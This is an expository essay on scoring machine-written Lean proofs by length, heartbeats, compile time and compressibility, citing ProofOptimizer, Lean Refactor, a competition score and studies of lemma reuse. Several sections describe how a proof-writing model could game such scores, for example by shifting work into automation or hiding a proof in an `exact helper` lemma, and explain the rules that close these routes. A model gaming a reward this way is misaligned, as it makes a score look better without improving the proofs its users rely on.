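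This is a reasonable rule about what to write down, but it doesn't guarantee that a calculation is small or show whether the calculation replaces an idea. Both issues became pressing in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 configurations, and used a computer for much of the proof that none of these can occur in a smallest counterexample.

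The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem differed in kind from earlier proofs because no person could survey all of it. Mathematicians believed the theorem partly because a computer run had succeeded, which he thought was closer to an experiment than to a proof. Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied that surveying is how people check a proof and doesn't determine whether something is a proof.

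Georges Gonthier, with help from Benjamin Werner, addressed the worry about the machine in 2005 by completing a proof in Coq. It uses a later list of 633 configurations and relies heavily on reflection. Gonthier wrote the checking program inside Coq and proved that any configuration it accepts can't appear in a smallest counterexample. Coq's kernel then ran the program. Readers no longer have to trust separate software. They still can't survey the calculation, but they can follow the theory around it, which explains why the list is complete and why passing the check rules a configuration out. That theory contains most of the ideas, and it is easier to find because the script leaves out the 633 long calculations.

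The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem has much less theory to find. It asks whether you can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no solution of a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, has all three numbers the same colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

The certificates for the two halves differ greatly in size. A colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 needs one bit per number, less than a kilobyte in total, and a simple program can check it. The certificate that no colouring reaches 7,825 takes up about 200 terabytes. A SAT solver produced it in about two days on 800 processor cores.

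The researchers also produced a 68-gigabyte version, from which a program can rebuild the full certificate by repeating part of the solver's work. This version leaves more for the checker to do, as a short Lean script does when it calls `decide`, but the argument is no simpler. A score based on size would favor the compressed file by a factor of almost 3,000, even though it doesn't help anyone understand why the limit is 7,825.

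### Is a short script any worse than omitted algebra?

Human authors leave out work too. A textbook that says "expanding both sides gives the result" leaves the expansion to the reader, and few readers complain. One could defend the word `ring` in a Lean script on the same grounds, and the defence holds up well for an identity such as

$$(a^2+b^2)(c^2+d^2) = (ac-bd)^2 + (ad+bc)^2.$$

Anyone who knows school algebra can do the hidden work. Both sides expand to a²c² + a²d² + b²c² + b²d², because −2abcd and +2abcd cancel on the right. The idea is the identity, which the statement gives in full. Writing out the expansion would lengthen the script and make the only interesting line harder to find.

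An exhaustive check differs in both respects. A reader could go through 5,000 pairs to confirm the theorem about m + n, but nobody would, and someone who did wouldn't learn why the theorem is true. It is true because the greatest common divisor of m and n is 8, so we can write m = 8a and n = 8b, where a and b have no common factor. Since mn = 896, ab = 14, so a and b are either 1 and 14 or 2 and 7. The smaller sum is 2 + 7 = 9, so the smallest possible value of m + n is 8 × 9 = 72.

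The short script doesn't hide this argument, because the longer script doesn't contain it either. ProofOptimizer made a brute-force proof shorter and slower without removing any insight. If a published proof said "checking all cases gives the result", readers would react differently than if it omitted some algebra, and an editor would probably ask whether there was a better way.

Many calls to automation fall between these extremes. A 2015 Putnam problem defines a sequence that starts 1, 2 and continues with aₙ = 4aₙ₋₁ − aₙ₋₂. The Lean version asks for a proof that 181 is an odd prime that divides a₂₀₁₅. Gu and colleagues obtained a proof of 82 tokens, shortened from 324. The shorter proof still states the main claim, that 181 divides a₅, a₁₅, a₂₅ and every tenth term after that. It proves this claim by induction and leaves the arithmetic to `simp_all` and `omega`.

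A patient reader can fill that in. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

$$a_{m+10} = 151316\,a_{m+1} - 40545\,a_m.$$

Since 151,316 = 836 × 181, the first term on the right is always a multiple of 181, so if aₘ is a multiple of 181, then aₘ₊₁₀ is too. The script omits the lucky factorization that makes the pattern continue, but it does show which pattern to look for, which is roughly as much as a terse textbook would provide.

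The proof that consists only of `omega` is harder to judge. The work it hides is short, and a reader who noticed that 24 × 50 is one more than 1,199 could reconstruct it. But noticing this is the whole difficulty of the problem, and the script gives no hint of it. The omission is convenient for someone who needs the result inside a larger proof, but it makes the script useless to a student who wants to know how to solve such problems, even though the script is shorter and faster than the original and uses a better method.

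### Helping a reader and misleading a score

Leaving out work helps a reader who can easily supply the missing part or doesn't need it. The same edit can also make a score misleading, if the score rises because the work has moved somewhere it doesn't count. An engineer who needs the AIME result once may be happy with the two-line proof, but the length reward wrongly counts it as an almost total simplification, because Lean now does far more work to reach the same conclusion.

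Comparing several measures can expose some of these cases. For the olympiad inequality, the token count, the number of supplied facts and the running time all fall, which suggests that the shorter proof dropped something unnecessary. For the AIME problem and the search over pairs, the token count falls but the running time rises, which suggests that the work has moved into the automation. A trainer could reject or penalise such edits.

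No comparison of this kind reveals that an idea is missing. The `omega` proof beats the 448-case check on both length and time, and it would also beat this version, which tells the reader something useful:

```lean
  have key : 24 * 50 % 1199 = 1 := by norm_num
  omega
```

The extra line states the fact that makes the problem easy, but `omega` doesn't need it, so the line makes the script longer and slightly slower to compile. A tool that removes unused claims would delete it.

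## Adding the cost of checking to the score

A length score doesn't count the work that automation does, but compile time includes it. Several groups have tried rewarding proofs that Lean checks quickly, either instead of or as well as rewarding short proofs.

### Seconds and heartbeats

Compile time is the number of seconds Lean takes to elaborate a proof and check the result. Researchers usually leave out the time needed to load the library, which depends mostly on what is already cached. The rest still varies from run to run, so Lu and colleagues compiled each proof five times on identical hardware and averaged the results. Times from different computers are even harder to compare. Lean Kernel Arena's *Rounds*, part of a public comparison of programs that check Lean proofs, warns that timings depend on the machine and that results from different rounds are not really comparable. In training,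 if two attempts need the same work but one runs on a busy processor, the other will get a higher reward.

Heartbeats avoid most of this problem. Lean counts one heartbeat for every thousand small memory allocations, so a proof gets essentially the same count on a laptop as on a busy server. Researchers turn off parallel elaboration before counting so that the count covers the whole proof.

Some slow work needs little memory, though. A long loop in compiled code may add almost no heartbeats, and the SAT solver behind `bv_decide`, which runs as a separate program, also adds almost none. Compile time includes the loop and the solver. Neither heartbeats nor compile time includes the proofs of library lemmas, because Lean checked those earlier.

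Both measures also include work that mathematicians wouldn't consider part of the proof. A reader knows from context which kind of addition x + y means, but Lean has to determine this, which can take a lot of searching in abstract algebra. A high count can therefore mean that the notation was hard to interpret rather than that the argument needed much calculation.

### Choosing rewrites by heartbeats

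Gu and colleagues repeated ProofOptimizer's eight rounds of rewriting on the same proofs, but in each round they kept the valid version with the fewest heartbeats instead of the shortest.

| | Original proofs | Selected for length | Selected for heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, average tokens | 334 | 75 | 96 |
| miniF2F, over 10% faster | – | 114 of 194 | 138 of 194 |
| miniF2F, over 50% faster | – | 56 of 194 | 81 of 194 |
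| PutnamBench, average tokens | 1,468 | 811 | 904 |

Average heartbeats fell from 36,300 to 10,400 on miniF2F and from 221,000 to 111,000 on PutnamBench. In the team's plot, no miniF2F proof got slower. The procedure makes this likely because it replaces a proof only when it finds one that needs fewer heartbeats.

Getting rid of the short but very slow proofs is worth the small increase of 21 tokens per miniF2F proof. The experiment probably understates what a heartbeat reward could do, because the team changed only how it selected candidates. The model that wrote them had learned from successful shortenings, so its training did not reward longer proofs that run faster.

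However, penalizing heartbeats does little to discourage padding. The linter's first pass shortened the miniF2F proofs by 9.2% but lowered their average heartbeats only from 36,300 to 36,200. The padded proof of `swap` also takes Lean very little computation to check. A reward for proofs that take less computation to check therefore has to be used alongside a length reward, not in place of it.

### How Lean Refactor uses a bank of strategies

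In May 2026 Lu and colleagues released Lean Refactor, which can aim for short proofs, fast proofs or proofs that work in a particular version of Lean. The weak correlation they found between length and compile time is compatible with Gu and colleagues' earlier description of length and heartbeats as generally correlated. Long proofs tend to need more computation than short ones, but a few short proofs need an enormous amount. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a proof of more than 130 lines compiles over 20 times faster than a version of a few lines. Correlations across different theorems are also of limited use to a trainer, who needs to know whether the shorter of two proofs of the *same* theorem is likely to take less computation to check.

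Lean Refactor rewrites proofs with an existing language model, without training it, and gives the model suggestions from a bank of 9,237 strategies. Each strategy describes a pattern to look for and how to change it, with an example. One strategy applies when a machine-written proof that two small matrices are equal proves a separate claim for each entry and then combines them. It suggests deleting those claims, splitting the goal into entries with one command, and simplifying all the entries together.

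To build the bank, the team collected about 200,000 pairs of long and short proofs of the same theorem. A language model shortened proofs of more than 50 tokens, wrote wordier versions of proofs below that length, and then described the differences as strategies. Including the wordier versions preserves tricks from proofs that were already concise, but their padding is artificial and may not resemble the padding that provers produce on their own.

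Each strategy comes with two further pieces of information:

- the median change in compile time across the pairs that use it
- the versions of Lean in which all of its shortened proofs still compile, out of three older versions that the team tested.

To shorten a proof, Lean Refactor retrieves the strategies that best match the code. To make a proof faster, it retrieves a larger set of matches and ranks them by speedup. To target a particular version, it removes strategies that failed there. The model then plans a series of edits, makes them one at a time, and gets up to three attempts to repair each edit that Lean rejects.

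The published algorithm accepts an edit only if it makes the proof shorter, and Lu and colleagues describe no other rule for fast proofs. Asking for speed therefore changes the suggested edits, but the algorithm would still reject a longer proof that ran ten times faster.

### Results for length, time and later versions

Lean Refactor removed an average of 88.4% of the tokens from miniF2F proofs and 70.4% from PutnamBench proofs. ProofOptimizer had removed 87.9% and 57.2% from the same proofs. Lean Refactor used Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial Google model, and ProofOptimizer used its own 7-billion-parameter model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the strategies. Without any strategies, Lean Refactor still removed 83.4% and 62.0%. On proofs from four research projects, it removed between 20% and 34%.

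The compile-time results depend on the choice of average. The table shows the average percentage reduction in compile time and the average number of seconds saved per proof.

| System | miniF2F, percentage | miniF2F, seconds | PutnamBench, percentage | PutnamBench, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofOptimizer, selected for length | −12.9% | 0.97 | 21.1% | 8.16 |
| Lean Refactor, no strategies | 26.6% | 3.02 | 36.3% | 7.05 |
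| Lean Refactor, random strategies | 28.4% | 3.11 | 35.1% | 6.77 |
| Lean Refactor, best-matching strategies | −104.0% | 1.46 | 37.1% | 8.97 |
| Lean Refactor, fastest matching strategies | 30.2% | 3.14 | 42.6% | 10.01 |

The −104.0% is the doubling of compile time mentioned earlier, yet the same rewrites saved 1.46 seconds per proof. Suppose nine proofs go from 10 seconds to 5 and a tenth goes from 1 second to 11. The nine improve by 50% each and the tenth gets worse by 1,000%, so the average change is a loss of 55%, even though the total time falls from 91 seconds to 56. One large slowdown can outweigh many improvements because a proof's compile time can fall by at most 100% but can rise by any amount. Someone rebuilding a library cares about the total, but someone training a model may prefer the percentage because it exposes large slowdowns.

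Information about speed helped only slightly on miniF2F, where random strategies did almost as well. The gain was clearer on PutnamBench. On the four research projects, the team measured heartbeats because timing a single proof inside a large project is hard. Choosing the fastest strategies reduced heartbeats by 3% to 11% on average.

Speed and length are measured in one version of Lean, but library maintainers also need proofs that survive updates. New releases rename lemmas and change what tactics do, which can break a proof of a theorem that hasn't changed. Lu and colleagues took proofs written for version 4.19 and compiled them in version 4.29:

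| Proofs that still worked | Original | ProofOptimizer | Lean Refactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, out of 194 | 140 | 161 | 166 |
| PutnamBench, out of 75 | 52 | 42 | 43 |

Shortening made miniF2F proofs more durable but PutnamBench proofs less durable. Removing a step removes something that could break, but the tactic that replaces it may depend on details that a later release changes. Measuring length therefore can't replace testing proofs directly in several versions. In such tests, filtering the strategies by version helped slightly, giving the shortest proofs in four of six combinations of model and Lean version, mostly by one to three percentage points.

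### A competition score with three parts

A competition at a workshop of NeurIPS 2026, a machine-learning conference, combined length, cost and compatibility into one score. Lean Refactor Arena's *Contributing*, its guide to suggesting problems, asks for proofs that are long and expensive and whose statements are identical, character for character, in several versions of Lean. Milikic, Đurić and Kunčak (2026), in *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen*, give the score as

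$$L = 100\left(1 - \frac{t}{t_{\text{ref}}}\right), \quad H = 100\left(1 - \frac{h}{h_{\text{ref}}}\right), \quad C = 100\,\frac{k}{m}, \quad S = \frac{L + H + C}{3}.$$

Here t is the number of tokens in the new proof, and h is the number of heartbeats it needs in the first version of Lean on the problem's list. t_ref and h_ref are the corresponding values for the original proof. The new proof works in k of the m required versions. If it fails in the first version, S is zero.

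Suppose the original proof has 1,000 tokens and needs 100,000 heartbeats, and every proof below works in all the required versions.

| Proof | Tokens | Heartbeats | L | H | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 |
| Very short, same cost | 100 | 100,000 | 90 | 0 | 100 | 63.3 |
| Half as long, much cheaper | 500 | 40,000 | 50 | 60 | 100 | 70.0 |
| Very short, much slower | 100 | 300,000 | 90 | −200 | 100 | −3.3 |

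A length reward ranks a 100-token proof above one with 500 tokens, while S ranks them the other way. In this example, saving one token changes S as much as saving 100 heartbeats. That rate depends entirely on the original proof. If its author had padded it to 2,000 tokens without adding heartbeats, saving a token would count for only 50 heartbeats, even though the theorem and its readers would be the same.

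The last row shows that H can go negative, since the formula as published has no lower limit. For a proof that works in every required version, S falls below zero when

$$\frac{t}{t_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{h}{h_{\text{ref}}} > 3.$$

Such a proof scores less than an invalid one. This does no harm in the competition, where an entrant can keep the original proof and score 33.3. In training, it would reward a model more for failing than for finding a valid but slow proof. Raising every negative H to zero would prevent that, but the 100-token proof would then score 63.3 however slow it became, and the score would again fail to penalize brute force. It would be safer to give invalid proofs a lower score than any valid proof can get.

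### The winning entry and the rules against shortcuts

Milikic and his colleagues at EPFL in Lausanne won the competition's track for open-source language models. By their own measurements, their proofs averaged 82.18 on 60 problems and passed all 127 required tests across versions. Since every proof earned the full 100 for compatibility, L and H together must have averaged about 73.

Their system ran one of Alibaba's Qwen models inside Codex, OpenAI's open-source tool for programming with language models. The model could search the library, inspect the goals before a tactic, find slow tactics, and test its rewrites. It had almost eight hours for each problem and worked on ten problems at a time. A separate program kept a rewrite only if it worked in every required version and raised S by more than 0.02 points.

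The condition about versions is stricter than the score. If a problem has two required versions, failing in the second lowers C by 50 points, and halving the original length raises L by the same amount. The score would therefore let an entrant trade compatibility for brevity, but the team's program did not allow this.

After the model had finished, a conventional program tried 16 kinds of small edit, such as deleting local claims and removing unneeded facts from calls to `nlinarith`. It improved 28 proofs but raised the average by only 0.11 points, so nearly all the improvement came from the model. One edit replaces a search with its result. For example, `exact?` can find a replacement for `tauto`. S does not penalize this when the heartbeats saved make up for the extra tokens.

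These figures are weak evidence of how far ordinary proofs can improve, because the organisers look for proofs with room to shorten. The examples they had already accepted ranged from 222 to 1,906 tokens. The Mathlib proofs that ImProver 2 could hardly shorten would have been much poorer candidates.

The score would mean nothing if entrants could move the proof somewhere it doesn't count. The instructions and checks used by Milikic and colleagues close the main routes:

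- **The statement is fixed.** Otherwise, an entrant could swap a difficult theorem for an easier one.
- **New lemmas outside the proof are forbidden.** Otherwise, an entrant could put the whole argument in a lemma called `helper` and submit the two tokens `exact helper`. Claims inside the proof are allowed because their tokens count.
- **The theorem can't prove itself.** Many of the problems come from existing projects, so a copy of the theorem could already be available under its own name. The checker rejects any test where the preceding code defines it.

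The instructions also ban new axioms, `native_decide` and new syntax. A custom command could otherwise expand one word into a complete proof. But entrants may cite any library lemma available in the required versions, and the instructions encourage the model to look for one. If the library contains a slightly more general theorem, citing it gives a nearly perfect score without simplifying the argument for someone who doesn't know that theorem.

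### Weights, limits and Pareto comparison

S weights its terms equally, but the weights could differ. If length has weight w and heartbeats have weight 1 − w, leaving out compatibility because both proofs pass, the 100-token proof scores 90w and the 500-token proof scores 50w + 60(1 − w), or 60 − 10w. The 100-token proof wins if w is greater than 0.6. Such a weight might suit someone who prints proofs in a book, but probably not someone who recompiles them every night.

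Weighted sums have a less obvious weakness. Imagine three proofs with the following fractions of the original's length and cost:

| Proof | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheap | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Lower scores are better. The balanced proof has a weighted total of 0.6 whatever the weights are. The other two proofs have totals of 1 − 0.9w and 0.1 + 0.9w, and at least one of these is always 0.55 or less. So the balanced proof never has the lowest total, although neither of the others beats it on both measures and a library's maintainers might well prefer it.

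A trainer could instead limit one measure and optimise the other. Lean already limits heartbeats, giving up on a proof after 200,000 by default. A trainer could choose the shortest proof that needs no more heartbeats than the original. In the earlier example, this rule would select the 100-token proof, while a limit of 50,000 heartbeats would select the 500-token one. Limits are easy to understand and prevent extremely slow proofs, but they don't reward savings below the limit, and tiny differences near it determine whether a proof qualifies.

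Pareto comparison uses neither weights nor limits. One proof beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The `omega` proof from the previous section beats the check of 448 values because it is both shorter and faster. Neither of the two shortened proofs in the Arena example beats the other, since one is shorter and the other takes less computation to check. Kinyon's proofs of 192 and 195 steps didn't beat each other either.

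Pareto comparison makes the fewest assumptions, so it suits a tool that shows an author several options. It is harder to use in training, because many pairs have no winner and those pairs provide no training signal. For a training reward, scoring by length with a limit on heartbeats seems the most sensible of the three. It stops the worst abuse of automation, and nobody has to decide how many heartbeats a token is worth. Gu and colleagues suggest instead that combining length and heartbeats could improve both readability and speed, but their experiment supports only the claim about speed.

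### Theorems that need a lot of computation

A penalty for computation does no harm when the comparison is between proofs of the same theorem, even if every known proof of that theorem needs a large calculation. Suppose every proof needs at least a million heartbeats, and one attempt needs 1.0 million while another needs 1.2 million. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, so the shared million cancels out and only the difference affects training. For the four-colour theorem, such a reward would favour a faster check of the 633 configurations, which would be an improvement even though it adds no new idea.

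Comparing scores across theorems causes problems. If the best possible proof still needs 90% of the original's heartbeats, H can never exceed 10, which will count as a poor result in an average over many theorems. The Lean Refactor Arena guide prefers proofs that take many heartbeats because they have "real search" in them. Some of that search may be avoidable, but a necessary calculation can take just as many heartbeats. A fixed limit on heartbeats is harsher still, since it can exclude such a theorem altogether. A limit relative to the best known proof would be fairer.

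Scoring by heartbeats can also favour the worse of two proofs of the same theorem. A general argument in abstract algebra may make Lean search for the right structures at every step, while a calculation with explicit numbers runs quickly. The general argument may still be the one that explains the result and applies elsewhere. One strategy in the EPFL entry is to spell out objects and types that are hard for Lean to infer. This saves heartbeats but can fill the script with details that a mathematician would leave out.

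### What a cheap, short proof can still lack

Adding heartbeats to the score doesn't protect explanatory steps. In the example with a 1,000-token original, a claim that takes 20 tokens lowers L by 2 points and S by about 0.7. If the claim doesn't save heartbeats or other tokens, S is higher without it. The EPFL clean-up program tries deleting such claims and keeps any change that gains more than 0.02 points. Saving a single token gains 0.033 points here, which is enough.

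A proof that is short and quick to check can still be impossible to reuse. *Proof-Refactor* (2026), a system for making machine-written proofs modular and readable, avoids optimising any single measure. It works in four stages and has a tactic that turns a fragment of a proof into a separate theorem. The competition's ban on new lemmas outside the proof would rule out this edit. Without the ban, an entry could win every problem by moving the whole proof into a lemma and writing `exact helper`. But a `helper` that ten other proofs could use might be the most valuable part of a rewrite. Scoring one proof at a time can't distinguish a useful lemma from one that only hides the proof's length, because the difference depends on whether other proofs use it.

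## Compression and the discovery of reusable lemmas

A score must count the total length of a whole collection of proofs, including their lemmas, to distinguish reusable lemmas from those that only make one proof look shorter.

### Counting the library with the proofs

Compressing one proof means finding a shorter script for one theorem while the library stays fixed. Compressing a body of proofs means choosing the library too. The combined size is the description length. For a library L and the proofs p₁, p₂ and so on that cite it,

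$$DL = |L| + \sum_i |p_i \text{ given } L|.$$

Here |L| is the total size of the library, including every definition, lemma statement and lemma proof, and the sum is the total size of the proofs when rewritten using the library.

Suppose several proofs need the same 40-token argument. An author can repeat it in each proof, or turn it into a lemma with a 15-token statement and use 3 tokens for each citation.

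| Proofs that need the argument | Repeated each time | Lemma and citations | Citations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 15 + 40 + 3 = 58 | 3 |
| 2 | 80 | 15 + 40 + 6 = 61 | 6 |
| 10 | 400 | 15 + 40 + 30 = 85 | 30 |

The lemma adds 18 tokens overall if only one proof uses it, but saves 19 tokens with two uses and 315 with ten. The last column shows the result when a trainer leaves the library out of the count. The lemma then looks like a large improvement even with a single use, which is the `exact helper` trick again. Counting the lemma's tokens removes the incentive to use this trick, so trainers don't have to ban new lemmas.

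As with `have` steps inside one proof, the number of uses a lemma needs to save space depends on how many tokens each use saves. If the argument took only 8 tokens, the lemma would need five uses.

*Direct cognition problem* (2026) describes a program that builds a library of formal proofs by a rule of this type. If a fragment has b symbols and occurs r times, giving it a name saves

$$(r-1)(b-1) - 2$$

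symbols, and the program adds the definition only if this is positive. A definition with one use always loses two symbols. Aryal uses what turns out to be the same rule, written differently, to decide which intermediate claims in a Lean proof are worth naming. Neither rule charges for writing out a statement, so both accept any fragment of four or more symbols that occurs twice. The program also adds definitions one at a time, so it can miss a better library that requires several changes at once.

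### What it costs to remove lemmas

Cut elimination, in logic, is the reverse of factoring out a lemma. A cut is a step that proves a claim and then uses it to prove something else, as `have` does in Lean. Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that every cut can be removed from a proof in standard logic. In Lean, this amounts to replacing each mention of a claim with the claim's own proof, so that proof appears once for each mention and disappears if the claim is never mentioned.

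Repeating an argument instead of proving it once as a lemma can make a proof much longer. Suppose that a property P holds for 0, that whenever it holds for n it also holds for n + 1, and that the goal is to show that it holds for 1,048,576 without using induction. Applying the rule twice proves the lemma that if P holds for n, it holds for n + 2. Applying that lemma twice proves another for steps of 4, and the 20th such lemma covers a step of 2²⁰, which is 1,048,576. The whole proof takes about 40 applications, compared with more than a million without the lemmas.

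Merging repeated parts doesn't help here, because every step of the long proof concerns a different number and nothing repeats exactly. The lemmas save space because they are general. Proofs can also use lemmas about lemmas, and Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov later showed that removing cuts can make proofs grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. In his 1984 paper *Don't eliminate cut*, the philosopher George Boolos gave an example of a proof that fits on a few pages with a few lemmas but wouldn't fit in the physical universe without them.

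Real proofs rarely come close to this. Aryal classified the intermediate claims in Mathlib, in OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and in two human research projects. One project formalises Carleson's theorem about Fourier series, and the other formalises a proof that a sphere can be turned inside out.

| | Mathlib | Human research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs with an intermediate claim | 17% | 33% | 47% |
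| Claims with no use | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Claims with one use | 74% | 77% | 82% |
| Claims with several uses | 25% | 22% | 16% |
| Proofs that are larger with their claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% |

About three quarters of the claims in Mathlib's proofs have exactly one use, so they organise the argument without shortening it. In every collection he measured, reusing the authors' own claims could halve at most 2.3% of the proofs. Lemmas shared between proofs save more. Copying each project's own lemmas into the proofs that cite them would make the median Mathlib project about 2.1 times as large, and the median OpenAI project about 2.8 times. (This difference looked significant in the first 67 OpenAI projects but not in all 94.)

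The largest compressions still available in Mathlib would probably not interest a mathematician. One is in a proof that the Cartan matrix of E₈, an 8 × 8 matrix, has determinant 1. The proof has 561,653 steps once its claims are expanded, and naming the repeated pieces would reduce it to 21,052. But a tactic generated those pieces while doing arithmetic, so naming them would explain nothing about the matrix.

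### Programs that look for lemmas

In 2010 Jiří Vyskočil, David Stanovský and Josef Urban built a program that compresses automatically found proofs by inventing definitions. *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms* (2025), which pursues a similar goal, recalls their observations that mathematicians rarely find the invented definitions interesting and that readers have to spend effort learning each one. Description length counts the text of a definition once and leaves out the effort every new reader spends learning it.

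The effort of learning definitions matters less if only a program uses them. *Twitch* (2026) describes a system that helps a prover with equations. If f(x, x) recurs in a proof, the definition g(x) = f(x, x) makes the proof shorter. The system finds the set of such definitions that best compresses the proof of a related theorem. It then makes the prover favor steps containing those patterns when working on a harder theorem. It doesn't add the definitions as axioms, because they would allow new inferences and enlarge the search.

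Wernhard applies compression to many proofs at once. He hypothesizes that a lemma is valuable if its proof compresses a large set of other proofs. His workflow generates a set of proofs, 100,000 in one case, and merges their identical parts. These shared parts provide candidate lemmas, and he discards any that are special cases of others.

None of this shows whether the lemmas resemble those a person would choose. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *REFACTOR* on Metamath's library of 27,220 theorems. They took a human proof that cites a theorem, replaced the citation with the theorem's own proof, and trained a neural network to find the inserted part. This replacement is cut elimination, and it produces labelled training data because the human author's citation shows which lemma belongs there.

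The largest network recovered exactly the right part 19.6% of the time on theorems that never appeared as targets in training. A compression method similar to the one from 2010 did so 1.7% of the time. In this test, looking for the most compressive pieces was a poor way to find the lemmas people had chosen.

The network also proposed new theorems, and 1,923 remained after Zhou and colleagues removed duplicates. Of these, 16 came from the library's human-written proofs and the rest from the expanded versions. Using the new theorems to rewrite the library eliminated about 407,500 proof steps, although they had not trained the network for compression.

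| | From expanded proofs | From the original proofs |
|---|---|---|
| New theorems | 1,907 | 16 |
| Theorems with at least one use | 670 | 14 |
| Total uses | 147,640 | 11,736 |
| Uses of the most popular theorem | 60,705 | 8,594 |
| Steps saved | 375,126 | 32,413 |

The 16 theorems average 733.5 uses each, but one of them accounts for nearly three quarters of the total. Dividing the steps saved by the number of uses gives fewer than three steps per use in both columns, so most of the benefit seems to come from theorems that save a few steps almost everywhere, rather than from lemmas that replace long arguments. Of the new theorems, 1,239 are never used, so a two-part count would exclude them.

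The new theorems helped an automated prover called Holophrasm. After Zhou and colleagues trained it on the rewritten library, it proved 632 of 2,720 test theorems, compared with 557 before. Theorems from the compression method raised the count from 557 to only 566. Of the 632 proofs, 31% used at least one new theorem, and together they used 141 different ones.

### Learned libraries with almost no reuse

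Researchers have also tried to make systems based on language models learn libraries as they solve problems. LEGO-Prover turns solutions in ordinary language into proofs for Isabelle, another proof assistant. One part writes proofs while another proves and modifies lemmas, and the two share a database. LEGO-Prover solved more problems than earlier systems, and its developers attributed this partly to its growing library of reusable lemmas.

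Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, searched LEGO-Prover's published logs for lemma reuse. The system had learned more than 20,000 lemmas. It received only 1,233 of them while writing its successful proofs, and exactly one of these appeared word for word in two solutions. A search for lemma names, to allow for small edits, found only six reuses. At 55 tokens per lemma, as in the earlier example, a library of 20,000 would take up 1.1 million tokens and save almost none.

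They found the same pattern in TroVE, which learns Python functions for solving word problems. TroVE ended up with 15 functions, and correct solutions reused them three times in 3,201 questions. The reused functions test whether a number is prime or a perfect square.

A library could still help as a source of examples to adapt. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) ran LEGO-Prover with newer models and measured how many words of each lemma would have to change for it to appear in a solution. The solutions borrowed from lemmas the system had retrieved. But a retrieved lemma was no more likely than any other to resemble parts of two different solutions, so the system was writing lemmas for single problems.

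The apparent improvement came from extra computing. Each LEGO-Prover attempt uses about 6 to 14 times as much computing as an attempt by Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system. In one comparison, both systems used GPT-4o on a fifth of the test problems. With equal numbers of attempts, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% and Draft-Sketch-Prove solved 23.1%. With equal computing, LEGO-Prover solved only 23.8%, essentially the same as Draft-Sketch-Prove.

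These results show that the size of a library, and even the success of the system that built it, are poor evidence of reuse. A two-part count would have revealed the lack of reuse immediately. The results don't prove that language models can't build useful libraries. Competition problems may have too little in common, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that standard libraries already contain most of what TroVE's questions share. Metamath's proofs, by contrast, repeat the same tiny logical steps thousands of times.

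### Compression as a sign of valuable mathematics

The recent paper *Compression is all you need* proposes that compressibility distinguishes the mathematics people care about from everything else that follows from the axioms.

The paper uses the way we write numbers as its model. Writing 999 as a row of ones takes 999 symbols. With extra symbols for ten and a hundred, it takes 27: nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones. A few new symbols shorten every large number because a number depends only on how many ones there are, not on their order. The paper proves that when order matters, no comparably small set of abbreviations can shorten all strings by more than a constant factor, because there are too many different strings.

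Mathlib looks more like the numbers. The median length of an entry stays at about 50 to 120 tokens however many layers of definitions lie beneath it, while the fully expanded length roughly doubles with each layer. The longest entry would expand to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. The paper suggests two measures of how interesting a theorem is. One gives a high score to a theorem with a short statement and a very long proof, and the other to a theorem that definitions greatly shorten. A refinement modelled on PageRank, Google's early method for ranking web pages, also credits an entry for supporting other valuable entries.

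The evidence covers only one side of the comparison, because the study includes no large collection of valid but pointless theorems to show that these compress badly. Only the mathematical model suggests that they would. Mathlib's contributors also deliberately split long arguments into short pieces, so the steady length of its entries partly reflects this practice.

A simple ratio of expanded length to written length can also give trivial theorems high scores. Mathlib's `infinitesimal_zero`, which states that zero is infinitesimal, has 8 tokens and expands to about 3.6 × 10³¹ symbols. It is a trivial special case of definitions with very long expansions, but this ratio would rank it above most well-known theorems.

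*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) nevertheless recommends that AI systems exploring mathematics look for compressible areas, because these are the most likely to be fruitful and explainable. This is a more modest and more plausible use of compression than ranking individual theorems. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) doubts that any single quantity can capture interest. Its method learns from mathematicians' selections and treats expanded size as one feature among several. It also cites network studies of Mathlib which found that how often other results use a theorem reflects its technical usefulness more than its depth. The new Metamath theorems fit that finding well, with thousands of uses that save two or three steps each.

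### Scoring a proof by how predictable it is

Compression can also use a statistical model of existing proofs in place of a list of lemmas. Aryal trained a simple language model on Mathlib's source code. It predicts each token from the four before it, and the energy of a text is the average number of bits needed to encode a token with those predictions:

$$E = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 P(t_i \mid t_{i-4}, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

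A token takes one bit to encode if the model gives it probability 1/2, and five bits if the probability is 1/32. Aryal splits long names into their parts, so `Nat.le_succ_of_le` becomes `Nat`, `le`, `succ`, `of`, `le`, and a new name made of familiar parts takes few bits. To avoid giving Mathlib an unfair advantage, he scored each of its projects with a model trained on other parts of the library.

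OpenAI's code takes 7.00 bits per token to encode, and Mathlib's takes 5.15. A random sample from OpenAI needs more bits per token than one from Mathlib 94% of the time. Differences in topic don't explain this, because OpenAI's median project needs more bits per token in all 17 areas of mathematics that Aryal could compare. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the machine writes unnatural proofs.

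The conclusion looks much weaker when human research code is the reference. The table gives each collection's energy and some measures of its proof terms.

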